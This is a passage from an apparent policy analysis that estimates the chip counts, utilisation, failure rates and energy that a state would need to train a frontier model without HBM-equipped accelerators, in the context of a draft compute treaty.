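With a three-minute delay, failures would raise the number of RTX PRO 6000s the state has to buy, relative to the baseline, to 1.4 to 2.1 times the earlier counts. With a 30-second delay, they would add only 4% to 7%. The shorter delay seems achievable but is unproven at this scale. A replica has 248 GPUs in the 31-stage layout, compared with thousands in Meta's system, so much less has to restart. Losing one replica for ten minutes would also slow training very little, since there are about 1,540 of them. Getting the others to carry on almost at once is the difficult part. *MoFa* (2025) gives average recovery times of 141 to 307 seconds, depending on the type of recovery.

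More optical modules also mean more faults in the network. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each adapter's link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure after 26 minutes. With 383,000 adapters, the first failure would come after seven minutes. But Araujo and colleagues' system spreads each transfer over many paths and drops any path that fails. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, one faulty module repeatedly cut four links to servers for a minute. Training slowed by about 25%, then recovered without a restart. A fault in an adapter's own module can still stop a run. Araujo and colleagues also tested the system on a small cluster of RTX 6000 cards, so it doesn't require chips with HBM.

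### Whether graphics cards fail more often

All these failure rates come from data-centre chips. Luo and colleagues write that such chips are generally expected to be more stable than gaming cards, but their own run was too small to give much evidence either way. It used 22,514 card-hours, and at Llama 3.1's rate H100s would have had about half a failure on average in that time.

Cards without HBM avoid HBM faults, which were the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU training, at 22.9%, and caused 17.2% of interruptions in the Llama 3.1 run, according to Lockwood. GDDR also has faults, so the net reduction in interruptions would be smaller.

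The best field data on a mixed cluster come from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 400 A40s, which use GDDR6, and 768 A100s and H100s. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that over two and a half years, Delta's GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. This suggests that the type of memory matters less than Meta's figures imply. However, unlike the A100, the A40 can't retire a bad memory address without a reset or stop a memory error from spreading to other programs. Delta's cards were also busy about half the time or less, whereas a training run would load them continuously for 100 days.

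Gaming cards may also produce wrong results without stopping. Haque and Pande (2009), in *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, tested graphics cards on more than 20,000 volunteers' computers and found memory errors on two-thirds of the cards, but none on cards in a controlled environment. The cards had no error correction and are long obsolete, but the contrast suggests that cooling and power supply matter. Silent errors in a training run are slow to trace. At Meta, seven faulty servers caused 37 interruptions, and finding the causes took hours to days.

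If the RTX PRO 6000s failed twice as often as the H100s, the run would still be productive 79% to 87% of the time with a 30-second delay. The state would also need spare servers. With one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and one day per repair, 184 spares would be enough, or 0.4% of the total. Cui and colleagues project a need for 5% to 20% more servers, based on Delta's record of 99.5% availability.

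A limited breach of 10^25 FLOP avoids nearly all of these problems. Its 7,700 RTX PRO 6000s would have a failure every four to six and a half hours, so restarts would take up at most about 4% of the time, even if each lasted ten minutes. One adapter per server would be enough, because sending data would take about 3 of the 34 seconds in each batch, or 8 at the speed Luo and colleagues measured. The network would need only about 960 adapters and two dozen switches.

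## Setting the utilisation from measured training runs

A state has to buy twice as many cards at 15% utilisation as at 30%, and it can't predict which it will get from the card's specifications. Measurements from real training runs are the best guide, but nobody has published any from a frontier-scale run without HBM. The evidence comes from small clusters of graphics cards and from a Chinese supercomputer built for science.

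### What counts as full speed

Developers work out utilisation from the speed of training, with a formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out:

utilisation = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak throughput

Some teams also count the arithmetic of attention, which adds only about 2% in the reference run. The choice of peak throughput matters much more, as the *Puro-2B* run on RTX 5090s shows.

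In the first phase of that run, Luo and colleagues measured a median of 238 trillion FLOP per second on each of 24 cards. This is more than the card's BF16 peak of 209.5 trillion. The card can exceed that figure because 72% of the operations used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is 419 trillion. To get a single peak for the mixture, Luo and colleagues add up the time each part would take at full speed:

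effective peak = 1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 trillion FLOP per second

Dividing 238 by 327 gives their utilisation of 73%. The same speed is 114% of the BF16 peak and 57% of the 8-bit peak. Only the 73% is a fair guide to a run in BF16, and it may be slightly low, because converting numbers to 8 bits takes time and a BF16 run doesn't need that step.

### Training on graphics cards

Sun and colleagues trained a slightly shortened version of Meta's open Llama 13B model on 64 RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 is the gaming card that preceded the RTX 5090, and it has 24 GB of GDDR memory. A batch of 128 sequences took 5.85 seconds, compared with 6.13 seconds on 32 A100s, which have HBM. The RTX 4090 cluster needed twice as many servers, but each cost a fifth as much as an A100 server, so Sun and colleagues call the cluster 2.5 times as cost-effective.

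Sun and colleagues report a utilisation of 35% for the gaming cards, which is 116 trillion FLOP per second divided by a peak of 330 trillion. That peak applies only when running totals are kept in 16 bits, and they kept theirs in 32 bits. Nvidia limits the gaming cards to 165 trillion FLOP per second with 32-bit totals. Against that peak, the cards reached 70%, almost the same as the A100s' 71%. On a larger model, with 34 billion parameters, the gaming cards fell to 61% and the A100s to 69%. Each figure is an average over the last ten of 100 batches, and none of the tests produced a finished model.

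*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes training software for a single server or workstation. On four RTX 4090s, the software trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 54% utilisation and a 32-billion-parameter model at 51%. These figures are for mixed 8-bit and BF16 training and use the same kind of weighted peak as Luo and colleagues. In BF16 alone, the two models reached 67% and 65%.

Software accounted for much of this. Nvidia's standard communication library uses the 4090s' connections poorly. The 14-billion-parameter model trained in BF16 at 2,900 tokens a second with that library, and at 5,200 with copying routines that Schultheis and Alistarh wrote themselves. Utilisation on the same four cards would have been about 37% with the standard library, instead of 67%.

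*Puro-2B* is the only one of these three projects to complete a large pre-training run. Luo and colleagues trained the model on 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days with 24 cards, then on another 960 billion in 7.2 days with 96 cards. They divided the work only by data and by layers, because exchanges within each layer would have been too slow. On 96 cards, each card's speed fell from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP per second, or 59% of the effective peak.

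The whole run used about 1.7×10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft treaty would require approval, even though the 24 cards used in the first phase have a combined BF16 peak equal to only five H100s. A limited breach would be about 600 times as large, and the reference run about 30,000 times as large. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74×10^24 FLOP for its 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on chips with HBM. Documented training with HBM therefore comes close to the size of a limited breach, while documented training on GDDR is hundreds of times smaller.

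### Why gaming cards do so well

A utilisation of 60% or 70% on a gaming card is less impressive than it looks, because Nvidia's limit slows only the arithmetic. The memory and links can then keep up more easily, which raises the utilisation even though the card does no more work.

The RTX PRO 6000, which doesn't have this limit on accumulation, will probably have a lower utilisation. The closest measured equivalent is the L40S, a data-centre card that also lacks the limit and has GDDR memory and the same processor design as the RTX 4090. Its BF16 peak is 362 trillion FLOP per second, 2.2 times the 4090's. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, four L40S cards trained the 32-billion-parameter model only 1.4 times as fast as four 4090s. The L40S cards' utilisation was 40% in BF16 and 29% in mixed precision.

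Part of the shortfall comes from heat or power. In a test that only multiplied large matrices, an L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP per second, three-quarters of its rating, while an RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its rating. The L40S is limited to 350 watts and the 4090 to 450. The RTX PRO 6000 can draw 600 watts, so it may throttle less than the L40S did. But there is no published run on a large cluster of RTX PRO 6000s, so 40% utilisation is a more sensible starting point for that card than the 4090's 65%.

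### How well clusters with HBM do

The baseline assumes 40% utilisation on H200s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 42% to 51% on four H100s for models of 560 million to 6 billion parameters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports scaling tests in which a 7-billion-parameter model ran at 144 trillion FLOP per second on each of 256 A100s, or 46% of peak. Total speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips.

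Other training runs on chips with HBM had much lower utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s spread over many servers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an average of 21% for pre-training a sparse model on B300s, which are Blackwell chips with more HBM than the H200. Including the slow period after each restart lowered that average to 18%.

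The following table compares these measurements. It uses the peak for 32-bit accumulation for the RTX 4090s, and "mixed" means 8-bit and BF16 operations with a weighted peak.

| Source | Chips | Memory | Parameters | Format | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090s | GDDR | 32 billion | BF16 | 65% |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 L40S | GDDR | 32 billion | BF16 | 40% |
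| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090s | GDDR | 13 billion | 16-bit | 70% |
| Luo and colleagues | 24 RTX 5090s | GDDR | 2 billion | Mixed | 73% |
| Luo and colleagues | 96 RTX 5090s | GDDR | 2 billion | Mixed | 59% |
| Sun and colleagues | 32 A100s | HBM | 13 billion | 16-bit | 71% |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 256 A100s | HBM | 7 billion | 16-bit | 46% |
| *Neurograf v1* | 4 H100s | HBM | 6 billion | 16-bit | 42% |
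| *Mecellem Models* | Many H100s | HBM | 4 billion | BF16 peak | 19% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | B300s | HBM | Sparse model | BF16 peak | 21% |

The type of memory explains very little of the spread in utilisation. The skill of the team and the fit between model and cluster seem to matter more, which makes the penalty hard to estimate. For example, comparing Sun and colleagues' 4090s with the *Beam* B300s would suggest that removing HBM triples utilisation. A fair comparison needs two clusters that equally good engineers have tuned for the same job, and only Sun and colleagues' tests come close to that.

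### A supercomputer with ordinary memory

China has run one very large training job without HBM. *BaGuaLu* (2022) describes the job, which used more than 37 million processor cores on the New Generation Sunway supercomputer. The system ran a sparse model with 14.5 trillion parameters at about 10^18 FLOP per second. The job was a speed test and did not produce a finished model.

According to *New Sunway*, each node has one 390-core processor, 96 GB of DDR4 (the ordinary DRAM of servers and desktop computers) and a BF16 peak of 55.3 trillion FLOP per second. The training job used 37 million cores, or about 95,000 nodes, with a combined peak of about 5.2×10^18 FLOP per second. It therefore reached about 19% of the peak of the nodes it used, or 17% of the peak of the whole machine, which has about 107,500 nodes.

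At that speed, the reference run would take 5×10^26 ÷ 10^18 seconds, or about 16 years. The lack of HBM has little to do with this, because the Sunway chip has slightly more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H200. Its memory delivers 307 GB a second, so its critical intensity is 55.3 trillion ÷ 307 billion, or 180 operations per byte, compared with 206 for the H200.

The machine is slow because each processor's peak arithmetic rate is only about one-eighteenth of an H200's. One reason is the old 14-nanometre manufacturing process (The Next Platform, *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*). Another is the design, which uses much of the Sunway processor's silicon for 64-bit arithmetic, needed for weather models but not for language models. Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, also a 14-nanometre chip but designed for AI, has a stated BF16 peak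 more than nine times as high. If that figure is right, design accounts for more of the gap with the H200 than the old process does.

The network is another likely cause of the low utilisation. *New Sunway* describes groups of 256 nodes with full-speed connections inside each group. The network between groups is oversubscribed by 16 to 3, so nodes have about a fifth as much capacity between groups as within them, which suits a sparse model badly.

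The Sunway result is more worrying for a limited breach. At 10^18 FLOP per second, a machine that China already had in 2022, without HBM, could in principle finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. In practice it would take longer, because failures would interrupt the run and full speed is easier to sustain in a short test. The machine is too well known to hide, so an agreement could deal with it by monitoring the site.

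### LineShine has HBM

China's newer LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen also uses general-purpose processors instead of graphics chips, but those processors include HBM, so the machine is not a second example of training without HBM. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, lists 32 GB of HBM and 256 GB of DDR5 per processor. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives the same amounts and counts 22,680 nodes with two processors each. The machine therefore contains about 1.5 petabytes of HBM, which inspectors would have to count.

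LineShine helps to separate the effect of memory from that of design. Its HBM delivers about 4 TB a second to a processor with a BF16 peak of 240 trillion FLOP per second, so its critical intensity is only 60. No chip considered earlier has such fast memory relative to its arithmetic. Yet according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, 40,960 of these processors reached 1.54×10^18 FLOP per second when training a 6.3-billion-parameter model for compressing satellite data. This is about 16% of peak, slightly less than Sunway achieved with DDR4.

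The comparison is rough because the two jobs used very different models, but it fits the other evidence that HBM alone doesn't produce high utilisation. Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine's engineers had to redesign much of their software together to keep the matrix units busy, partly because the HBM is small and data had to be moved constantly between it and the DDR5.

### From 96 cards to hundreds of thousands

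There is little public evidence on graphics-card clusters between Luo and colleagues' 96 cards and the hundreds of thousands in the reference run. Moore Threads' *MTT S4000* advertises a "linear speedup ratio" above 91% for a cluster of a thousand of its GDDR cards. This ratio measures how much speed per card the cluster keeps as it grows. It doesn't measure utilisation, because a cluster with low utilisation can also scale well. Tom's Hardware reports that a thousand-card cluster trained a 3-billion-parameter model in 13.2 days, supposedly without a fault. Moore Threads has since offered clusters of up to 10,000 cards, but their actual performance is unknown, according to Tom's Hardware.

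Luo and colleagues' measurements show that each card runs slower when cards are added without enlarging the batch. They kept the batch at 1,536 sequences when they went from 24 cards to 96. The time per batch fell from about 13.0 seconds to 4.0, when four times as many cards should have cut it to 3.3. These times fit a simple model in which 12 seconds shrink in proportion as cards are added and one second, for exchanging gradients and other fixed work, does not. On 384 cards with the same batch size, the fixed second would take up more than half of the time per batch. Speed would drop to about 108 trillion FLOP per second per card, or 33% of the effective peak.

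The reference run wouldn't follow that curve, because its model and batch are much larger. Each of its 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s would do about 1.6×10^15 FLOP per batch, twice as much as each of Luo and colleagues' 96 cards. Efficiency depends on the ratio of this work to the data each card has to exchange, and on how evenly the software can spread the work across the cards.

Sun and colleagues also tested their method with 32 sequences per batch instead of 128, which imitates a cluster of 2,048 cards. Each batch took at most 1.9 seconds, compared with the 1.5 seconds it would have taken with no loss of efficiency, so utilisation fell from 70% to about 54% at worst. The test reproduces the emptier pipeline of a large cluster but not its network or its failures.

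No measurement covers a run of this scale, so the best check is to add up the time one batch of the reference run would take on 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s. The table uses the 31-stage layout with eight slices per sequence and one network adapter per card. It assumes that the card falls as far short of its rated speed as the L40S did, and that no communication overlaps with arithmetic.

| What takes the time | Seconds per batch |
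|---|---|
| Arithmetic at the rated peak | 3.1 |
| Running at 75% of the rated peak | 1.0 |
| Less efficient multiplication of thin slices | 0.6 |
| Exchanges within each layer, inside a server | 2.7 |
| Pipeline bubble | 1.4 |
| Exchanging gradients between servers | 0.7 |
| Total | 9.5 |

Useful arithmetic would take 3.1 of the 9.5 seconds at the rated peak, so utilisation is 33%. If each failure stops the run for 30 seconds, utilisation falls to between 29% and 31%, which makes 30% a reasonable central figure. The 30% already includes the pipeline bubble and short restarts, so increasing the chip count to cover those losses would count them twice.

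A similar calculation for 921,000 RTX 5090s gives a utilisation of about 39% before failures. Those cards are more likely to reach their rated speed, and each has less data to exchange, but they need thinner slices and have a larger pipeline bubble. They also fail more often as a group, which lowers utilisation to between 29% and 33%.

### A range of 15% to 40%

The largest risk of lower utilisation is slow recovery from failures. If each failure stopped the RTX PRO 6000s for three minutes instead of 30 seconds, overall utilisation would be only 12% to 20%. Poor organisation could reduce it by a similar amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a job to randomly chosen servers in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because network traffic gets congested. Several teams got 16% to 21% from supercomputers and HBM clusters, which also suggests that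 a competent team can end up near 15% on its first attempt at a new scale.

At the high end, engineers could overlap half of the exchanges within layers with other work, and the card might sustain 95% of its rated speed. The batch would then take about 6.8 seconds, and utilisation after failures would be slightly above 40%. To go much higher, engineers would have to do better on a huge cluster than Schultheis and Alistarh did on four L40S cards in one workstation.

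The utilisation estimate for the limited breach should be higher within this range, because its pipeline stays full and failures reduce its utilisation only slightly. If four cards share each layer instead of eight, a similar calculation gives about 38%. Using 30% for the limited breach as well is cautious and probably overstates the number of cards by a quarter.

For a purpose-built chip with links as fast as the H200's, 40% utilisation is the natural assumption, and 30% allows for a less mature chip design and less mature software.

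The chip formula, applied to runs of 100 days, gives these counts:

| Run and chip | At 15% | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run, RTX PRO 6000 | 766,000 | 383,000 | 287,000 |
| Reference run, RTX 5090 | 1.84 million | 921,000 | 691,000 |
| Reference run, purpose-built chip | 424,000 | 212,000 | 159,000 |
| Limited breach, RTX PRO 6000 | 15,300 | 7,700 | 5,700 |
| Limited breach, RTX 5090 | 36,800 | 18,400 | 13,800 |
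| Limited breach, purpose-built chip | 8,500 | 4,200 | 3,200 |

Compared with 146,000 H200s at 40% utilisation, a run at 30% utilisation needs 2.6 times as many chips with the RTX PRO 6000 and 6.3 times as many with the RTX 5090. At 15%, these penalties double to 5.2 and 12.6. The higher penalties assume that the state's rival still reaches 40%, which makes sense for a race against an experienced developer. But a state whose engineers get only 15% from graphics cards would probably fall short of 40% on H200s too. If it reached 20% on H200s, losing HBM would still multiply its chip count by only 2.6 or 6.3, although it would need twice as many cards as in the central estimate.

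## Calculating the energy and the share that memory takes

There are two ways to estimate the energy of a training run. Adding up the energy of every operation and every byte moved gives memory's share separately. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power covers the whole chip but doesn't break the total down by component. Together, they show that the reference run would use 2.3 times as much electricity on RTX PRO 6000s as on H200s, and 4.9 times as much on RTX 5090s. Memory accounts for only a small part of either figure.

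### Adding up operations and bytes

Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, describe a tool that estimates energy from components, for both training and inference. For each chip it calculates:

energy = sum of (amount of each activity × its unit energy) + static power × time

The activities are arithmetic operations, bytes moved at each level of memory, and bytes sent to other chips. Static power is what the chip draws when idle, so wasted time adds to the run's energy use.

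The unit energies come from published measurements, and the difficult part is counting the activity. TokenJoule works out the sequence of programs that a chip runs in each training step and divides every matrix multiplication into tiles that fit in on-chip memory. It also tracks which data are still in the chip's cache when the next program needs them, because only the missing data have to come from DRAM. When Karfakis and colleagues left the cache out of the model, their estimates of HBM traffic on A100s were wrong by 263% on average, compared with 5.3% for the full model.

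They checked these counts against hardware counters in 151 runs and found an average error of 3.3% on A100s and 6.6% on H100s. They then predicted energy on A100s without fitting anything to the measured runs. The average error was 4.4% for 43 single-chip training runs and 3.0% for 27 training runs on two to eight chips. All of these chips have HBM, so nobody has yet tested the tool's energy estimates for other memories in the same way.

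For an A100, the tool assumes that each 16-bit matrix operation takes 0.70 picojoules (pJ) and each byte read from HBM takes 105 pJ. Reading one byte therefore takes as much energy as 150 operations.

### The energy to move a bit

Karfakis and colleagues also compare three memory systems that each deliver 1,555 GB/s to the same processor. The figures are in picojoules per bit.

| Memory | DRAM and its connection | Path across the processor | Total |
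|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on an A100 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| GDDR7 on the board | 10.0 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| LPDDR5X behind a switch | 15.5 | 8.5 | 24.0 |

With HBM, nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into moving data across the processor after it leaves the memory. That part is the same for all three types of memory, so GDDR7 uses 2.2 times as much energy as HBM to move data to the edge of the processor, but only 1.4 times as much in total.

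LPDDR5X takes the most energy per bit only because of the switch. The DRAM takes 5.0 pJ per bit, and the links and switch take the other 10.5. The same memory soldered close to the processor would take about 13.5 pJ in total, almost the same as HBM. Wu and colleagues put the idle power of LPDDR5X at about 8 milliwatts per gigabyte, compared with 50 to 100 for HBM3E and 120 for GDDR7.

LPDDR5X's weakness is its low bandwidth per package. Delivering 1,555 GB/s takes about twenty packages, but only sixteen fit around the largest processor. Matching the bandwidth of an H200 would take 63 packages.

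Other published figures for HBM range from 3 to 7 pJ per bit, mostly because they count different things. Wu and colleagues give 3 pJ for reading HBM3E, and Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, cite 3.44. Dividing the approximate power by the approximate bandwidth that Ma and Patterson list for each memory gives about 3 pJ per bit for HBM4, 7 for LPDDR5 and 29 for DDR5 server memory. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) gives energies per 64-bit access equivalent to 5.5 pJ per bit for HBM2 and 20 for older server DRAM.

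The best measurement on the baseline chip is higher than any of these. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured three H200s running a program that did almost nothing but read memory. The memory drew up to 248 watts while delivering 4.52 TB/s, which is 6.9 pJ per bit, including the power it draws just to stay on. Power also depends on the data. In separate tests on HBM2, it rose by 29% when the contents made every wire on one internal connection switch constantly.

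| Source | What the figure covers | HBM | GDDR7 | LPDDR5 or 5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reading from the device | 3 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Ma and Patterson | Device power ÷ bandwidth | 3 | – | 7 |
| Karfakis and colleagues | DRAM and its connection | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.0 (soldered) |
| Olgun and colleagues | All memory power in an H200 | 6.9 | – | – |
| Karfakis and colleagues | The same plus the path across the processor | 13.1 | 18.5 | 13.5 (soldered) |

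All the figures in an estimate must come from the same row. Using 3 pJ for HBM and 18.5 pJ for GDDR7 would make GDDR7 appear to use six times as much energy, but Wu et al. and Karfakis et al. both put the ratio for the memory alone at about two.

A newer generation of HBM may not widen this gap much. Wu and colleagues assume that HBM4 needs 2.2 pJ per bit, about a quarter less than HBM3E. But Olgun and colleagues extended their model to HBM4 and found that it saves only 4% to 10% at the same speed. At each generation's top speed, with the more cautious of their voltage assumptions, HBM4 saves nothing over HBM3E.

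### What memory adds to each operation

The effect of these differences depends on the arithmetic intensity of the work. At 300 operations per byte, HBM adds 105 ÷ 300, or 0.35 pJ, to the 0.70 pJ that each operation uses, for a total of 1.05 pJ. GDDR7 adds 0.49 pJ, which brings the total to 1.19 pJ, 14% more than with HBM. Switched LPDDR5X adds 0.64 pJ, which brings it to 1.34 pJ, 28% more. With soldered LPDDR5X, the total would be about 1% higher than with HBM.

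| Operations per DRAM byte | Memory energy per operation: HBM | GDDR7 | Switched LPDDR5X | Increase in the sum with GDDR7 | With switched LPDDR5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.70 pJ | 0.99 pJ | 1.28 pJ | 21% | 42% |
| 300 | 0.35 pJ | 0.49 pJ | 0.64 pJ | 14% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 pJ | 0.15 pJ | 0.19 pJ | 5% | 11% |

The reference run is probably nearer the bottom row, because its matrices are so large that even thin slices reach about 800 operations per byte. A sparse model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts reach about 220, falls between the top two rows. At 150 operations per byte, memory bandwidth would already limit an RTX PRO 6000, so lost time would be a bigger problem than the energy per bit.

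These percentages are low because the chip uses each byte it reads from memory for many operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts one 64-bit DRAM access at 1,300 to 2,600 pJ in an older technology, against a few picojoules for an operation. But at 300 operations per byte, a chip does 2,400 operations for every such access, so the energy of the access is spread very thinly. The usual warning that moving data takes far more energy than computing applies to text generation for a single user, which reuses each byte very little.

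The simple sum leaves out traffic within the chip. According to Karfakis and colleagues, moving a byte takes 38 pJ from the A100's cache and 13 pJ from the smaller memories beside the arithmetic units. With common sizes of 128 by 256 numbers for tiles and 64 by 64 for sub-blocks, each kind of traffic adds about 0.4 pJ per operation. The total with HBM rises from 1.05 to 1.9 pJ per operation, and the increases at 300 operations per byte shrink to 8% and 15%.

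But the A100 is an old chip, and newer ones do arithmetic more efficiently. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1.0 pJ per operation for an H100 on large matrix multiplications, counting everything on the card. GDDR7 uses an extra 5.4 pJ per bit, or 0.14 pJ per operation at this intensity, which is 14% of the H100's total. For switched LPDDR5X, the extra energy is 29% of that total. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the simple sum gives a reasonable estimate for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100.

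As another check, an H200 at 40% utilisation and 300 operations per byte reads or writes about 1.3 TB/s. At the measured 6.9 pJ per bit, that takes 72 watts, or 10% of the chip's rated 700 watts (perhaps slightly more, because idle power doesn't shrink with traffic). Memory that used twice as much energy per bit would add another 10%. The 248 watts that Olgun and colleagues measured are 35% of the rating, and Adiletta and colleagues say that 30% to 40% of an accelerator's power budget is reserved for memory. Both figures are for memory running at full speed, and pre-training uses far less bandwidth than that.

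The training calculation uses TokenJoule's unit energies, but Karfakis and colleagues compared memories for a model answering users. When users needed fast replies, HBM produced 12% to 15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7 and 25% to 29% more than switched LPDDR5X. When slower replies were acceptable, GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, because it had 128 GB per chip rather than 40 GB and could handle more users at once. Capacity can therefore matter more than energy per bit, but the training calculation leaves it out.

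### More capacity and stacked memory

Karfakis and colleagues found that memory capacity has a large effect on energy use in training too. They simulated 64 A100s training a 70-billion-parameter model and doubled one feature of the chip at a time. Doubling the memory capacity cut energy per token by 28%, a larger reduction than from doubling either the bandwidth or the arithmetic speed. The extra capacity saved energy by eliminating recomputation and allowing each layer to be split over fewer chips. They got this saving only when they searched again for the best way to divide the work, and with the old division, no upgrade saved more than 6%.

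This favours a purpose-built chip with 256 GB of LPDDR. The reference run would gain less than 28%, because its activations already fit without recomputation. A limited breach on cards with only 32 GB could require full recomputation, which would raise the energy by about a third, well above the 14% added by GDDR7's higher energy per bit.

Karfakis and colleagues also simulated DRAM stacked on the processor, the approach Dongfang Suanxin takes with the DF1000. Because such a chip is hard to cool, they limited it to 250 watts, compared with 400 for an A100. With the same arithmetic units as the A100, the stacked chip generated text 1.85 times as fast but trained only 1.17 times as fast, because training depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. At 200 watts, it trained more slowly than the A100. If both chips drew their full limits, the 250-watt version would use about half as much energy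 per token in training as the A100. Without a power figure for the DF1000, it is unknown whether that chip achieves a similar saving.

### Working from rated power

The component method says what GDDR7 would do to an otherwise identical chip. A state that buys graphics cards gets a different chip altogether, so the estimate also needs the other method:

energy = number of chips × rated power × time

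The next table applies this to the reference run, using the chip counts and utilisation from earlier. We assume the purpose-built chip draws about 730 watts, since it has 92% of the H200's peak throughput and GDDR7 adds 14% to the energy per operation.

| Chip | Number | Utilisation | Rated power | All chips together | Energy over 100 days | Energy per useful operation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
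| H200 | 146,000 | 40% | 700 W | 102 MW | 245 GWh | 1.8 pJ | 1 |
| Purpose-built, GDDR7 | 212,000 | 30% | 730 W | 155 MW | 370 GWh | 2.7 pJ | 1.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 383,000 | 30% | 600 W | 230 MW | 550 GWh | 4.0 pJ | 2.2 |
| RTX 5090 | 921,000 | 30% | 575 W | 530 MW | 1,270 GWh | 9.2 pJ | 5.2 |

The H200's 1.8 pJ per useful operation is much more than the 1.0 pJ that Adiletta and colleagues measured on an H100. Chips in training draw only about three-quarters of their rated power on average, according to Epoch AI, which reduces the 1.8 pJ to about 1.3. Communication and the power a chip draws while it waits could plausibly account for the remaining 0.3 pJ, so the two methods agree reasonably well for the H200. The graphics cards have no equally good measurement of energy per operation, so rated power is the best guide for them.

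### Servers, network and cooling

Chips account for only part of a data centre's electricity use. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from a US national laboratory with published benchmark data to find what a whole H100 server draws. When 64 servers trained a 175-billion-parameter model, each drew 7.67 kilowatts on average. This is 1.37 times the combined rating of its eight chips, but an estimate based on the server's own 10.2-kilowatt rating would have been a third too high.

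Graphics cards can account for a smaller share of a server's power. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two RTX PRO 6000s while it ran a trained model. The cards used only 55% to 59% of the power. In one test, the server drew 1,406 watts, of which its two CPUs took 333 and fans, power conversion and other parts took 274.

In a server with eight cards, the power drawn by the main processors is shared among more cards. If the fans and conversion losses grow in proportion to everything else, the server would draw about 6.4 kilowatts, or 1.33 times the cards' combined rating. This is close enough to the H100 server's ratio of 1.37 that 1.37 can be used for every chip here. A state that fitted only two cards in each server would need 1.7 to 1.8 times the power the cards draw.

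The network adds the 90 watts per adapter worked out earlier, with one adapter per chip, except for RTX 5090s, where four chips share one. Cooling and power delivery add another 20%, the figure Epoch AI uses.

| Chip | Servers, including chips | Network | Cooling and power delivery | Total | Energy over 100 days | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 140 MW | 13 MW | 31 MW | 184 MW | 440 GWh | 1 |
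| Purpose-built, GDDR7 | 212 MW | 19 MW | 46 MW | 277 MW | 670 GWh | 1.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 315 MW | 35 MW | 70 MW | 420 MW | 1,010 GWh | 2.3 |
| RTX 5090 | 726 MW | 21 MW | 149 MW | 896 MW | 2,150 GWh | 4.9 |

Newkirk and colleagues' figures already include the interconnect of a small cluster, so the table counts a little of the network twice. The penalties hardly differ from those for the chips alone, because most of the overhead grows with the chips.

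Epoch AI calculates nearly the same power draw with a different method. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.03 to include other hardware, by 0.75 for average draw and by 1.2 for cooling and power delivery. For 146,000 H200s, that gives 187 megawatts, compared with 184 in the table. But its energy estimate for Grok 4, a run of the same size, is 310 gigawatt-hours, compared with 440 for the reference run, because Epoch assumes 246 million chip-hours instead of 350 million. That chip-hour figure implies that xAI's chips reached 57% of their BF16 peak, which is high but possible if some of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. Epoch warns that its FLOP and chip-hour figures are both uncertain because they rest on vague public statements.

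### Why the penalty is so much larger than the memory share

Replacing HBM with GDDR7 adds at most about 14% to the energy of the reference run, but training on RTX PRO 6000s more than doubles it. Most of the difference comes from the rest of the chip and from how well the cluster uses the chip. The table splits the chips' energy penalty into factors that multiply together.

| Factor | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
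|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 instead of HBM, at 300 operations per byte | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Nvidia's limit on 32-bit accumulation | 1 | 2 |
| Other differences in chip design | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% utilisation instead of 40% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Penalty | 2.2 | 5.2 |

The factor of 2 is correct only if an RTX 5090 without the limit could run at full speed within its 575 watts. It would probably have to slow down somewhat, so the limit accounts for less of the extra energy than the table shows, and the card's design accounts for more.

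These cards carry circuits for graphics and usually run at higher clock speeds than data-centre chips. A higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, and the energy of an operation rises with the square of the voltage. A state that designed its own chip could avoid most of this extra energy use, which is unrelated to memory. That is why the purpose-built chip's penalty is only 1.5, or about 1.1 if it also reached 40% utilisation.

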